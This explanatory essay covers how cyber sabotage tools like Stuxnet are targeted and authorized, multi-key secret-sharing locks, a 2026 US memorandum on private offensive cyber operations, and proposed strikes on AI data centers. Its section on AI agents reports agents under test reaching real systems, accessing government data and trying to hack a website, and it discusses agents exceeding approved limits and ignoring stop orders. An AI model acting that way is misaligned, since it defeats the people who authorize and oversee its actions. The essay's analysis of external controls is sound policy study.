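That error happened to make the program harmless, but a mistake in the other direction could have made it treat every network as Israeli. Even a check that worked perfectly would not have made the attack defensible, because the target was a civilian water supply and the code contained a message about poisoning the population.

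Some attackers don't use self-spreading code. In December 2025, someone placed DynoWiper, a program that destroys data, on the network of a Polish energy company. Moutos (2026), in *Under the Hood of DynoWiper*, reports that investigators linked it to Russian state-aligned attackers. The attackers probably put it in a directory shared by the company's computers, according to Channel Post MEA's *ESET Identifies New Data‑Wiping Malware ‘DynoWiper’ Targeting Polish Energy Company*. They had chosen the victim themselves by breaking into its network. The company's security software limited the damage. ESET says it blocked the program from running.

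Attackers' programs now check their surroundings often enough that the research organization MITRE catalogues the practice. MITRE's *Execution Guardrails* lists a program that avoids Russian computers and another that quits when it detects tools for analyzing it. The second check helps the attacker avoid discovery but doesn't protect bystanders. Stuxnet's limits may have done both, since a breakdown at an unrelated factory would have attracted investigators. An attacker who limits a program only to keep it hidden has little reason to keep those limits once it has been discovered.

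### When is a cyber weapon targetable?

Steven Bellovin, who also wrote about the locks on nuclear weapons, took up this problem in 2016 with Susan Landau and Herbert Lin. They denied that cyber weapons are indiscriminate by nature, and their draft paper set two conditions for a targetable one:

1. Its users must be able to direct it against explicitly designated targets.
2. Its direct effects on those targets must do as little harm as possible to systems that the attacker has not chosen.

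A program can meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose a weapon correctly identifies a foreign ministry's mail server and shuts it down. If the health ministry relies on the same server, hospitals may lose their mail as well. The attacker has to know what depends on the target, which is often harder to discover than the target itself. For this reason, Bellovin, Landau and Lin stressed that precise attacks require a great deal of intelligence.

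Stuxnet's sabotage meets the first condition about as well as any known example. Its spread is harder to judge. Each infection elsewhere did little harm, but version 0.5 shows that the makers could have caused fewer of them.

In *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons*, the security specialist Aitel (2016) first objected to the draft's definition of a weapon, which included programs that steal information as well as those that destroy things. He thought this confused the whole argument and asked whether the malware Gauss would be a weapon. The objection matters for any authorization rule because governments spy far more often than they sabotage, and a rule strict enough for sabotage would be hard to apply to every act of espionage.

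Aitel also doubted that internet addresses could identify a target. Organizations reuse them, several people can share one, and an enemy's address may later belong to someone else. The draft had suggested that governments might publish the addresses of protected systems, such as hospitals, or place an identifying file on those systems. Aitel replied that it would be simpler to defend or disconnect them. His point about addresses is a good reason to prefer Stuxnet's kind of check, which identified physical equipment, but few targets are as distinctive as an enrichment plant.

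They disagreed most sharply over reuse. Bellovin, Landau and Lin warned that others could take apart a captured weapon and cheaply make copies. Aitel called this "not a real risk" and asked whether anyone had built another Stuxnet from the original code. He argued that such tools are whole systems, not just pieces of code. He added that if precise attacks are so demanding, it is odd to worry so much about their proliferation.

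He was probably right about Stuxnet's sabotage code, which is of little use against a plant that isn't like Natanz. The parts that break into computers are easier to reuse, and Stuxnet itself is evidence of this. According to Symantec, it exploited one flaw that an earlier worm had used, another that a hacking magazine had described in 2009, and a third that a different malicious program had exploited in 2008. A year after Aitel's review, NotPetya spread partly through a tool that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed and an unknown group had published. The tool was leaked, not captured in an attack, but once it was public anyone could add it to a program with no limits.

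Bellovin, Landau and Lin suggested that an attacker could reduce this danger by disclosing the flaws afterwards so that potential victims could patch them. Aitel doubted that disclosure does much good. The NotPetya attack partly supports his view. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw about three months before the attack, but many organizations had not installed it. NotPetya could also use stolen passwords to get into patched computers.

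### Why limits do not replace authorization

A targeting constraint reflects what the attacker already believes. Stuxnet could detect whether certain drives were running at certain speeds, but it could not determine what Iran intended to do with the uranium, or whether sabotage would slow the program or lead Iran to retaliate. If the attackers had been wrong about the plant's purpose, their code would still have damaged the same equipment.

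If the attackers' intelligence misdescribes the equipment, the check will probably fail and nothing will happen. If they describe the equipment correctly but misjudge what it is for, the check will succeed and the attack will go ahead. Like a coded lock on a nuclear weapon, a technical safeguard of this kind can't prevent a well-executed attack on a target that should have been left alone.

These limits also don't restrain an insider. Nothing in the accounts of Stuxnet suggests that the person who introduced it had to enter a code from a superior. A disgruntled employee with a working copy could presumably have released it, and it would still have targeted Natanz. Only a separate control over release, such as a lock that opens only with several people's consent, would address that danger.

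Someone who captures a cyber weapon's code can also remove its limits. Stuxnet's makers kept the stop date and the rules for USB sticks in a block of settings, which they could change without rebuilding the whole program. Anyone else who learned to alter that block could do the same. A modern nuclear weapon can disable itself after too many wrong codes, but someone who captures a program can make another copy after every failed attempt. Encryption like that in Gauss protects the payload better, though not from its makers, who have the original.

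Those people are also the most likely to loosen the limits, because they want the operation to succeed. Stuxnet version 0.5 spread only through engineers' project files, but by June 2009 its makers had changed it to spread across networks by itself. It is not publicly known whether the officials who authorized the operation also had to approve that change.

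## Could a multi-key lock govern a cyber sabotage tool?

A lock that opens only when several people consent might stop an insider from releasing a program like Stuxnet. Cryptographers have known how to build such a lock since 1979. But it would protect a program less well than a coded lock protects a warhead, because people can copy programs. And once someone had unlocked the program, the lock would no longer control it.

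### A warhead and a program

A warhead contains uranium or plutonium that few governments can produce, so a state can count its warheads and look for any that are missing. A program is harder to track because an employee can copy it while leaving the original in place. A lock on a warhead secures the weapon itself, but encrypting one copy of a program does little good if a readable copy survives on a developer's laptop or a backup drive.

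Access to the target is the scarce part of a cyber operation. Feaver and Geers explain that the most advanced attacks exploit a flaw that only the attacker knows about. They also cite Michael Hayden, the former CIA director, who said that a president can choose to bomb a factory at any time, but a sophisticated cyber attack takes months or years of preparation. The target's owners can undo that work by installing an update, perhaps without knowing that anyone had broken in. A cyber weapon may therefore stop working while officials are still debating whether to use it, whereas a warhead can be stored for years.

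A program can't resist tampering as a modern warhead can, because a thief can study a copy on his own computers and guess as often as he likes. If the program only asks for a password, a skilled programmer can delete that step. Encryption is much stronger because the thief lacks the readable code, and designers can make the key too long to guess. A 128-bit key, a common length, has about 340 trillion trillion trillion possible values. A computer that tried a trillion a second would need more than ten billion billion years to try them all.

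Testing is harder for a program than for a warhead. Engineers can try a warhead's lock repeatedly on a bench, and the warhead will not change much in storage. A program's makers can build a replica of the target, but the real target's owners may replace a controller the following week. The lock also adds code that might contain a mistake, like the faulty location check in ZionSiphon.

Nobody can call back a ballistic missile after launch. A program that stays connected to its makers is easier to control, since they can order it to stop, at least until defenders cut the connection. But unlike a warhead, which explodes only once, a program can keep acting for years.

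### Sharing a key among several people

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) introduced a method, now called threshold secret sharing, that could let any two of three officials unlock a program together. Each official would hold a share that reveals nothing about the key on its own. If each held a full copy of the key instead, any one of them could act alone. Cutting the key into thirds would give each official part of the secret, and one death would make the key unusable.

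Shamir, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began with a puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up documents so that any six of them, but no fewer, can open the cabinet. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks, one to keep out each possible group of five, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's method instead gives each scientist a single number.

It works because two points determine a straight line, while many lines pass through any one point. The secret is the height of the line at x = 0, and each official receives the height at a different point. For example, if the secret is 7 and the randomly chosen slope is 5, the line is y = 7 + 5x. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means dividing by 17 and keeping only the remainder.

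| Official | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 7 + 5 = 12 | 12 |
| x = 2 | 7 + 10 = 17 | 0 |
| x = 3 | 7 + 15 = 22 | 5 |

If the officials holding 12 and 5 consent, they can work out the line. Between x = 1 and x = 3 it changes by 5 − 12 = −7, which is 10 modulo 17, so the slope is 10 / 2 = 5. Going back one step from 12 gives the secret, 12 − 5 = 7. The officials holding 12 and 0 get the same secret, because their slope is −12, which is also 5 modulo 17. The officials holding 0 and 5 also get a slope of 5, and going back two steps from 0 gives −10, which is 7 modulo 17.

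The official who has only the 12 learns nothing about the secret. A secret of 3 with a slope of 9 would produce the same share, and so would a secret of 15 with a slope of 14. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely. Ordinary arithmetic would reveal a little, because an official who knew that the slope was a positive whole number could conclude that the secret was less than 12.

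This improves on split knowledge, in which each person knows half of the code. A dishonest holder of one share would still have to try all 10,000 possible four-digit codes, while someone who knew half of the digits would have to try only 100. A real key needs a prime far larger than 17, since anyone could try 17 values by hand.

To require three people, the method uses a parabola, because three points determine one. It can also be extended to require any k of n shares. Shamir recommended making n one less than twice k, as in three of five. In that case, the holders can recover the key after losing two shares, and a thief who steals two of the remaining three learns nothing about it. The method helps with both halves of the always/never dilemma. Officials can also replace every share without changing the key, so that a share stolen last year can't be combined with one stolen today.

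Some people can hold more shares than others. For a company where any three executives can together sign a check, Shamir suggested giving the president three shares, enough to sign alone. A government that used this arrangement for a weapon would let one person unlock it alone.

### Locking the payload

The part of a sabotage program that does the damage is called the payload. A government could put it under several people's control as follows:

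1. The builders encrypt the payload with a random key and destroy every readable copy.
2. A secure device splits the key, gives each key-holder a share and erases the original.
3. Operators receive the encrypted program. They can copy it and move it, but they can't run the payload.
4. When enough key-holders consent, they enter their shares. A device rebuilds the key, decrypts the payload and erases the key again.

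Encrypting the payload is safer than encrypting only the target data, such as the equipment labels the program looks for. Encrypting the target data would hide the target from anyone who captured the program, but the operators would still have a working weapon, and an insider who understood it could supply his own target.

The arrangement is weakest at the first step. Nobody can prove that the builders destroyed every readable copy, and the people who wrote the payload could probably write it again. The second step requires everyone to trust the device, because the shares would be pointless if it secretly kept the key.

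The fourth step ends the key-holders' control. Shamir's example of a machine that signs company checks helps explain why. The machine accepts cards from three executives, rebuilds the signature key, signs one check and destroys the key, so the executives have to agree again before it can sign another. A machine that decrypts a payload produces the weapon in readable form. Anyone who gets hold of it can copy it and use it on a different target, even if the key has been destroyed.

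A signed order would come closer to providing that check. The program would act only on an order signed by enough key-holders, and each order would name one target and carry an expiry date. Operators would need a new order for another target. This would keep honest operators within what the key-holders had approved, but someone with the readable code could remove the signature requirement. A careful government would use both methods, encryption to guard against thieves and signed orders to guard against operators who might exceed an approval.

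The lock can only count shares, so it does nothing to prevent a common-cause error.

### Access, placement and damage

Sabotaging a distant machine usually involves three decisions, which may be months apart: to break into the network, to leave a destructive tool there, and to set it off. Each decision could require a separate key, because the risks differ.

The first step in cyber sabotage, breaking into a network, is ordinary espionage. Governments do it constantly, so a rule requiring a cabinet minister's consent for every intrusion would soon be abandoned or become a formality. Consent from two senior officials at different agencies might be enough, especially if one of them knew whether another part of the government was already inside the same network.

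Leaving a destructive tool behind is dangerous because a defender who finds it can't tell whether anyone meant to use it. Feaver and Geers write that a victim has to treat cyber espionage, especially at a sensitive military site, as a possible first step toward war. They mention Nitro Zeus, a reported American plan to disable Iran's air defenses, communications and crucial parts of its power grid. An attack on that scale would presumably need tools in place beforehand, and Iran might have reacted strongly if it had found them. The foreign ministry therefore has good reason to want a key at this stage, before anything is broken.

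Causing damage should require approval from the most senior key-holders. If the payload stays encrypted until they approve, an approval for spying can't gradually turn into an approval for sabotage. The team that broke in has no usable weapon before that, and the officials who consented months earlier have to reconsider a situation that may have changed.

But this works only if somebody can reach the tool after placing it. Stuxnet's makers could not count on that at Natanz, so they built the program to start the sabotage automatically. For an isolated target, the key-holders have to approve the damage before the tool goes in, so one approval covers both placement and damage. Even on a connected network, an alert defender may be able to copy a payload when it decrypts itself on the victim's computer.

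### Is there time to ask?

The main argument against requiring several keys is that it would slow the response to an attack. Feaver and Geers point out that a cyber attack often does its damage before a commander can collect evidence and prepare a response. Even pre-delegation might then be too slow, and defenders would need software that responds automatically. Surprise adds to the problem because nobody can be familiar with every technique; antivirus companies were collecting more than 100,000 new samples of malicious code a day. Political leaders also seldom understand the technical choices, and the attack might have taken another form by the time they worked out what was happening.

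Feaver and Geers nevertheless have two reservations. One is that a missile's path shows where it came from, while a hacker can hide behind computers in several countries. When the Pentagon discovered malicious code on US Central Command's networks in 2008, it presumed a foreign intelligence agency was responsible but could not establish which one. The Pentagon responded by banning flash drives throughout the military, but a commander with advance permission to retaliate might have struck the wrong country.

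Feaver and Geers's other reservation is that cyber attacks do much less harm than nuclear ones. The effects are often temporary, and the president will normally be alive and reachable. Leaders therefore have less reason to accept the risks of pre-delegation than they had with nuclear weapons. They also concede that many cyber operations move at human speed, in steps that defenders can notice and interrupt, which weakens part of the argument from speed.

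They conclude that advance permission makes most sense for defense. An administrator can discard hostile traffic or isolate an infected machine without knowing who sent the code. For the most serious attacks, they imagine US Cyber Command ending a single malicious process on the attacking computer or, if that is impossible, shutting the computer down. Shutting it down needs more caution because the computer might also support a public health service.

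None of this is a strong argument against requiring several keys for a sabotage tool. An operation that takes a year to prepare leaves time for three officials to review the plan, and Feaver and Geers say that an aggressive counterattack may not need pre-delegation because it requires so much planning. Requiring several keys is harder when an opportunity suddenly starts to close, for example because the target's owners schedule an update. Key-holders could prepare for this by approving the attack in advance, against one named target and for only a few weeks.

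### The American memorandum of August 2026

The United States now has a published rule on who must approve certain cyber attacks, although it relies on paperwork instead of cryptography. The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), which President Trump signed on August 12, creates a program in which vetted American companies attack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. The companies may spy on the groups' computers or disrupt and destroy them. Two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, oversee the program, which is part of the National Coordination Center.

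| Decision | Whose consent the memorandum requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A company joins | Justice or Homeland Security, by contract after vetting | The detailed standards |
| A company spies on or disrupts a criminal group | The executive directors, in writing, for every operation | Whether both directors must agree |
| An operation targets an American or raises certain legal issues | Any authorization the law requires, such as a court's, before the directors approve | Which cases need a court |
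| An operation is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force | The directors may not approve it | Who else could, if anyone |
| An operation might interfere with another agency's work | Agencies must go through a process to avoid conflicts | Whether one agency's objection blocks the operation |

It is unclear whether one director can approve an operation alone or both must agree. One clause lets them approve operations by personnel of their own departments "after coordination with each other", so a director could presumably hear the other's objection and go ahead anyway. Another clause requires "the Program Executive Directors" to review every proposal and approve it in writing, which seems closer to requiring both signatures. The required operating procedures could settle the point.

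Requiring two directors to sign would not make them independent. Both would read the same proposal, which may come from the company that wants to carry out the operation. If the government ends up paying companies for each operation, the companies will have a reason to make doubtful targets look certain. The directors also work for cabinet members whom the president can dismiss.

The memorandum bars attacks on groups that are part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction. But it tells officials to assume that a group is neither unless "clear intelligence" establishes a connection. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, warns that governments fund some criminal groups, direct others and coerce still others. Telling them apart could take months of intelligence work, and the chance to act might pass in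 the meantime. The assumption avoids much of this delay by resolving doubt in favor of attacking. CSIS reads the memorandum as forbidding action against any group associated with a state, but the wording is less strict and would still allow an attack on a gang that took some money from a government but chose its own victims.

Other agencies have a stake in these choices, because a company might wreck a server that American spies were watching. Chertoff (2026) notes in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* that the government once had a robust process for avoiding such conflicts. The first Trump administration ended it in 2018 so that military commanders could act more freely. Chertoff thinks the new requirement may be an admission that the government needs to move more slowly as it involves private companies.

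The memorandum separates spying from disruption, but it doesn't clearly cover planting a sabotage tool that stays dormant. An operation counts as surveillance if its main purpose is to collect information, including information for a later attack. Planting a dormant tool doesn't fit that definition, and the tool hasn't yet disrupted anything. The text also doesn't forbid the directors from approving spying and disruption together.

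After approval, the government depends largely on the company to report problems. A company that discovers it has gone beyond the approved limits, for instance by hitting a computer in the United States, must stop and report it immediately. It must also report if it believes an approved operation might kill someone, though the memorandum does not expressly require it to stop. The departments may require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks its contract.

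This is the reverse of a permissive action link, because the company may well have working tools and need only the government's permission. In Defense One's *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns*, an unnamed founder of an American cybersecurity company says that "a private-sector person" will now push the button instead of a law enforcement officer. If the departments kept the payloads encrypted until they approved an operation, the company would need the departments to unlock its tools, though it could still write others.

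The operating procedures were due on October 11. Four days later, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was still laying the groundwork and had not settled how to pay the companies or what protections to give them.

### When an AI agent carries out the operation

The directors approve an operation before it starts. That works reasonably well if people then do what the proposal describes, but less well with an AI agent, a program that chooses its own steps toward a goal.

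In 2026, AI developers disclosed incidents in which agents under test had reached real systems outside the test. According to a September Nextgov headline, OpenAI's agents also accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website. Someone had presumably approved these agents' tasks, but approving a task means approving a goal and some starting conditions, not the hundreds of choices that follow. Requiring approval from five people instead of one would not have changed what the agents did next.

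The same thing could happen in the government's new program. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* warns that using AI agents makes offensive operations more likely to exceed their approved limits, and at machine speed. An agent that bypasses its limits is by definition outside government supervision, as Chertoff observes, so the company could be liable for what the agent does. The duty to stop begins only when the company discovers the problem, and by then a fast agent might have entered several more networks.

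Key-holders could keep more control by approving an operation in stages. The agent would start with access to one network and would need further approval to enter another or run a payload. Encrypting the payload would offer limited protection, because a capable agent might write its own destructive code or delete files with ordinary tools on the victim's computer. The restrictions therefore also have to cover the agent's passwords and network connections, and someone other than the agent has to enforce them.

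Stopping an operation should take fewer people than starting one, as in a Minuteman squadron. A cyber operation could require three of five key-holders to start it but let any one of the five stop it. It could also stop unless the key-holders renewed their consent every few hours. An enemy could then end the attack by cutting their link to it, but that risk is tolerable for most sabotage. The halt has to work from outside the agent, by closing its connections or canceling its passwords, because an agent that has already exceeded its instructions may also ignore an order to stop.

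## What would a strike on a foreign AI data center involve?

One proposal for keeping any state from using AI to dominate the others relies on the threat of cyber operations and missile strikes on data centers. A government can sometimes halt a cyber operation partway through, but it can't undo a missile strike, so its reasons for the strike have to be right before launch.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

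*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state racing alone toward superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals would have reason to act whether the state lost control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or kept control, which would leave them at its mercy. A state that understood this might decide not to race.

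The three think this is already the situation, because AI projects are so hard to protect. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. Burying one could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A buried data center would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

They arrange the possible attacks on a ladder, from the least to the most severe. The last column is an inference from their descriptions.

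| Step | Examples | Would the victim notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages and breaking into their phones | Probably not |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting the training data or the model itself; making chips fail more often | Perhaps not |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling cooling systems or a nearby power plant; deleting code | Yes, though perhaps not who did it |
| Physical attack | Destroying data centers or their power plants | Yes |
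| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centers; threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI | Yes |

Hendrycks and his co-authors say physical attacks are "likely unnecessary" and want states to get better at cyberattacks so they can avoid physical ones. Covert sabotage is attractive because training a large model often goes wrong by itself, so an attack can pass for an accident. But this also weakens deterrence, because a developer who blames a failed training run on a software bug learns nothing about the rival's resolve and will try again.

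The threat can deter only if each side knows that the other is prepared to act. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to spell out the escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centers far from cities and letting rivals inspect them, which would make a state less likely to destroy one that only runs consumer services.

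### Would rivals attack, and would the leader stop?

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is. He assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the saboteur.

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence (about 70 percent).
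2. If so, China will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months (about 60 percent).
3. If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent. These are one researcher's judgments, but they show how several steps can each be fairly likely and still be unlikely to all happen.

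The second claim faces the most serious objections. China may fear that an attack on American soil would bring fierce retaliation, especially because AI data centers also support the economy and the military. It might also see no need to attack if it expects to catch up by stealing the leading model.

AI progress also lacks a clear red line because it is gradual, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. The United States could make each training run a little larger than the last without ever giving China an obvious reason to act. Delaney replies that an unclear threat can still deter. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, but the possibility probably makes it more careful. China could also show where its limits are by starting with small attacks. This reply is fair for the lower steps of the escalation ladder, but it works less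 well for missiles, since even a small missile strike on American territory would be an act of war.

The third claim could fail if the leading state kept going. It might move the work underground or spread it over many sites. Delaney thinks this would be slow and expensive, and might give China time to catch up.

Other strategists would prepare for dangerous AI without trying to stop it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. This plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks, does not require anyone to judge correctly when a rival has gone too far.

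### What the August 2026 report recommended

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has considered the reverse case, in which China might be ahead. Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration, wrote CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published on August 27, 2026. The paper examines how the United States and China would compete if AGI were imminent or already existed, but it doesn't predict whether or when AGI will arrive.

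One of the report's nine recommendations is that the government run a simulated crisis, so that officials can work out in what circumstances, and by what means, they might try to keep China from building AGI. Other recommendations include diplomatic channels with China, better tracking of AI progress, and preparations to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

The report discusses strikes as one option for a state that has fallen behind. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes parts of this discussion. Stokes suggests that such a state could try sabotage by infiltrators or hackers, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The final option is missiles and bombs, which he calls "the most dangerous".

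The headlines gave a different impression. TechRadar's read like an instruction to bomb. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, presented an option as a proposal. Wilkins's headline, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026), was more accurate, because the report does treat strikes as something to consider. But Wilkins and TechRadar both wrote that the report takes AGI to be inevitable, when AGI's arrival is only an assumption the report makes to study the consequences.

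The coverage had some basis, since an exercise on when to intervene would have to include military options, and a government that has rehearsed a strike can order one more easily. But the exercise could also lead officials to conclude that the United States should never carry out such a strike.

The Chinese press reacted angrily. The state-run Global Times called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and stressed that CNAS has long advised the US government. It warned that the global digital order would collapse if countries could simply declare a rival's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a "strategic threat". The Chinese-language site 华侨网 called the idea extremely reckless in the headline of *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), but acknowledged that a think tank's report is not a US government decision. It also quoted the American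 arms analyst William Hartung, who said it would be reckless to attack data centers over how China might use them in the future.

According to 华侨网, Stokes said at an online event on September 3 that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would justify such measures. Answering that question may be the most useful purpose of an exercise, since officials would have to say what they need to know before anyone proposed a target.

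### The drones that hit Amazon

No state is publicly known to have bombed a data center to stop an AI project. The nearest evidence comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. Within days, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. These were commercial cloud facilities, which rent computing to many kinds of customers, and the attacks were not preventive strikes on an AI project. They are therefore better evidence of the physical and civilian effects of a strike than of whether it would delay a rival.

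Accounts differ on the date, but drones probably hit the Emirati sites on March 1. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* gives that date for the strikes in the Emirates and says the one in Bahrain followed soon afterwards. Brookings gives March 1 for all three sites. The Intercept (2026) places the attacks three days after the war began, which would be March 3. That is probably when the fuller story came out. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) dates the reports of drone hits on the Emirati sites to March 3 and mentions earlier reports that debris from a strike had shut down an AWS center.

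Iran's intentions are harder to establish. The Intercept calls the attacks deliberate and the first of their kind on private data centers. That seems right for the Emirates, where drones struck two sites directly. In Bahrain, a drone reportedly landed nearby, and Just Security could not tell whether it had missed the data center or was aimed at something else. According to Brookings, Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. That could be true if the drone missed, but Iran had a reason to claim a hit on a prominent American company even if the drone was aimed at something else.

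AWS reported structural damage and interrupted power, and its fire suppression systems caused water damage. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food delivery apps. Amazon urged customers to back up their data in other regions, and the Emirati sites were still not working normally on March 11. A strike on a data center that both trained AI models and served the public would probably disrupt ordinary life in the same way.

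### What the law requires

Just Security's analysis applies the law of armed conflict, which governs how states fight once a war has begun. A data center is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and damaging it would bring a definite military advantage. A center that stores military intelligence or runs AI for military operations could meet both tests, but a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon would not be enough. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) also concludes that a commercial data center supporting military AI may qualify in some circumstances.

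An attacker unsure whether a site is a military target has to presume that it is civilian. Iranian state television said that Iran had launched the attacks "to identify the role" of the data centers in supporting its enemies. Just Security points out that an attacker has to identify a site's role before attacking it. It found no public evidence that any military was using the sites and concluded that the strikes were unlawful if no military was using them or was almost certain to use them.

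Many data centers serve both military and civilian customers. The United States and Israel hold that military use generally makes the whole building a target, and that the attacker need not count the loss of civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross and many others disagree. They hold that the attacker must weigh that loss against the military gain and choose a less destructive method, such as a cyber operation, where feasible. Both sides agree that the attacker must count the people inside and any civilian buildings nearby.

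These tests would be hard to meet for a strike on an AI project. According to Just Security, the data center must be supporting the military now or be nearly certain to do so; having once trained a model that the military later used is not enough. The advantage also can't be speculative, but the case for a preventive strike is largely about what an unfinished system might do.

Just Security leaves aside whether Iran had any right to attack the Emirates and Bahrain. For a strike in peacetime, the first legal question would be whether the state had a right to attack at all. The UN Charter prohibits states from using force against one another, with narrow exceptions such as self-defense. A state would find it hard to claim self-defense against a computer program that a rival had not finished building.

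### Four things a decision-maker would have to believe

A leader could have good legal advice and still be wrong about the facts. A preventive strike on an AI project makes sense only if the leader is right about at least four things:

1. The project is at the site that the missiles will hit.
2. The site is doing the dangerous work, such as training a new model, and not just answering customers' questions.
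3. The project has crossed, or is about to cross, a threshold that makes it a grave threat.
4. Destroying the site will delay the project long enough to be useful.

If each of the four beliefs has an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is about 41 percent. At 90 percent each, the chance is about 66 percent.

The first is probably the easiest to establish. The largest AI data centers are hard to hide, and the Modern War Institute at West Point expects the biggest campuses to become high-value strategic targets. But a project can spread its chips across several sites, and it has reason to do so if it expects an attack.

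It is hard to tell from outside whether a data center is training a new model, because the same chips can also run an old one. A satellite can photograph the building and its cooling equipment but not the software inside. To find out, the attacker would need a source within the project, access to its network or the kind of inspections that MAIM's proponents want.

The third would probably cause the most argument. CNAS warns that AGI might emerge gradually or in ways outsiders can't observe. It also argues that a state with AGI would not automatically become dominant, since it would first have to turn the technology into wealth or military power. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants had to judge whether technical claims about AI were true, including some from an American company that wanted government support. A government considering a strike would face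 the same difficulty, because the people who best understand a rival's progress often work for its competitors.

### How much delay would a strike buy?

A published model, built with guidance from Delaney, addresses the fourth belief. It estimates that destroying computing hardware would delay a rival's progress toward superintelligence by roughly one to five years. None of the simulated strikes in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years.

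The model starts from a forecast of U.S. and Chinese computing capacity. It assumes China's share of the world total falls from about 14 percent to 9 percent by the time of the strike. It then adds software progress, because better methods let developers train an equally good AI system with fewer chips. A simulated strike removes some of the hardware, and the delay is the extra time the country needs to reach the same level of AI.

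| What the attacker destroys | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| 50 to 90 percent of a country's existing capacity, once | Little delay |
| The main factories that make and package advanced chips | Nearly ten times the peak delay, but only if the attack comes early |
| Both | Not much more delay at the peak, but the attack stays effective for longer |
| Both, followed by 90 percent of new capacity every month | The longest delay |

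An example helps explain the first row. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing capacity and doubles it every year. A strike destroys 90 units, leaving 10. If the chip factories still deliver the planned 100 units over the next year, the country ends that year with 110 instead of 200. A year later it has 310 instead of 400, and the year after, 710 instead of 800. The loss stays at 90 units while the total grows, so it matters less each year.

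The government could also seize the surviving chips and give them to its best developer. In the model, the government hands over 90 percent of them. In the example, a developer that had 30 percent of the country's capacity would have expected 60 units after a year without a strike. After the strike and the seizure, it would have 99, so the attack would have helped the project it was supposed to stop.

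These results assume that the defender keeps racing at full speed. Private investors might stop paying for data centers that could be bombed, which would lengthen the delay unless the government replaced their money. The model covers only attacks on computing hardware and its supply chain, not cyberattacks or sanctions. Its results also depend heavily on its estimate of software progress, since a country whose methods improve quickly needs fewer new chips to recover. Nobody can test these results against a real case. The damage to Amazon's sites shows that an attack can disrupt a data center for more than a week, but not how long a determined government would need to rebuild an AI program.

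An attacker would also have to hit several dozen targets, including both data centers and chip factories. Some of the most important factories are in Taiwan, so striking them could damage the attacker's own AI industry and draw another country into the conflict.

The model also makes it harder to hold the third and fourth beliefs together. An attack on the chip factories would cause the most delay if it came early, when a government would have little evidence that the rival's AI was dangerous. By the time the evidence was strong, most of the chips the rival needed would already be installed.

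Even a two-year delay would help only if people used the time, such as by negotiating limits or making AI safer. The strike itself would make both harder, because the rival would have a new reason to distrust any agreement and would probably move its project into protected military sites, where outsiders could see less of it.

### Months to decide, minutes to respond

An AI project's rivals have far longer to respond than the ten minutes or less a president may have during a nuclear attack, because building large data centers and training models in them takes months or years. Delaney expects even a period of very rapid AI progress to last months or years, long enough for a rival to notice and respond. Planning attacks on dozens of sites would also take time.

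A sudden technical breakthrough could shorten the time available. So could the end of a training run, because developers can copy a finished model's files to another site. An attacker who expected a dangerous model to be finished within a week would feel pressure to act. But a week is about a thousand times as long as ten minutes, and it leaves time to seek a second source or ask the rival government for an explanation.

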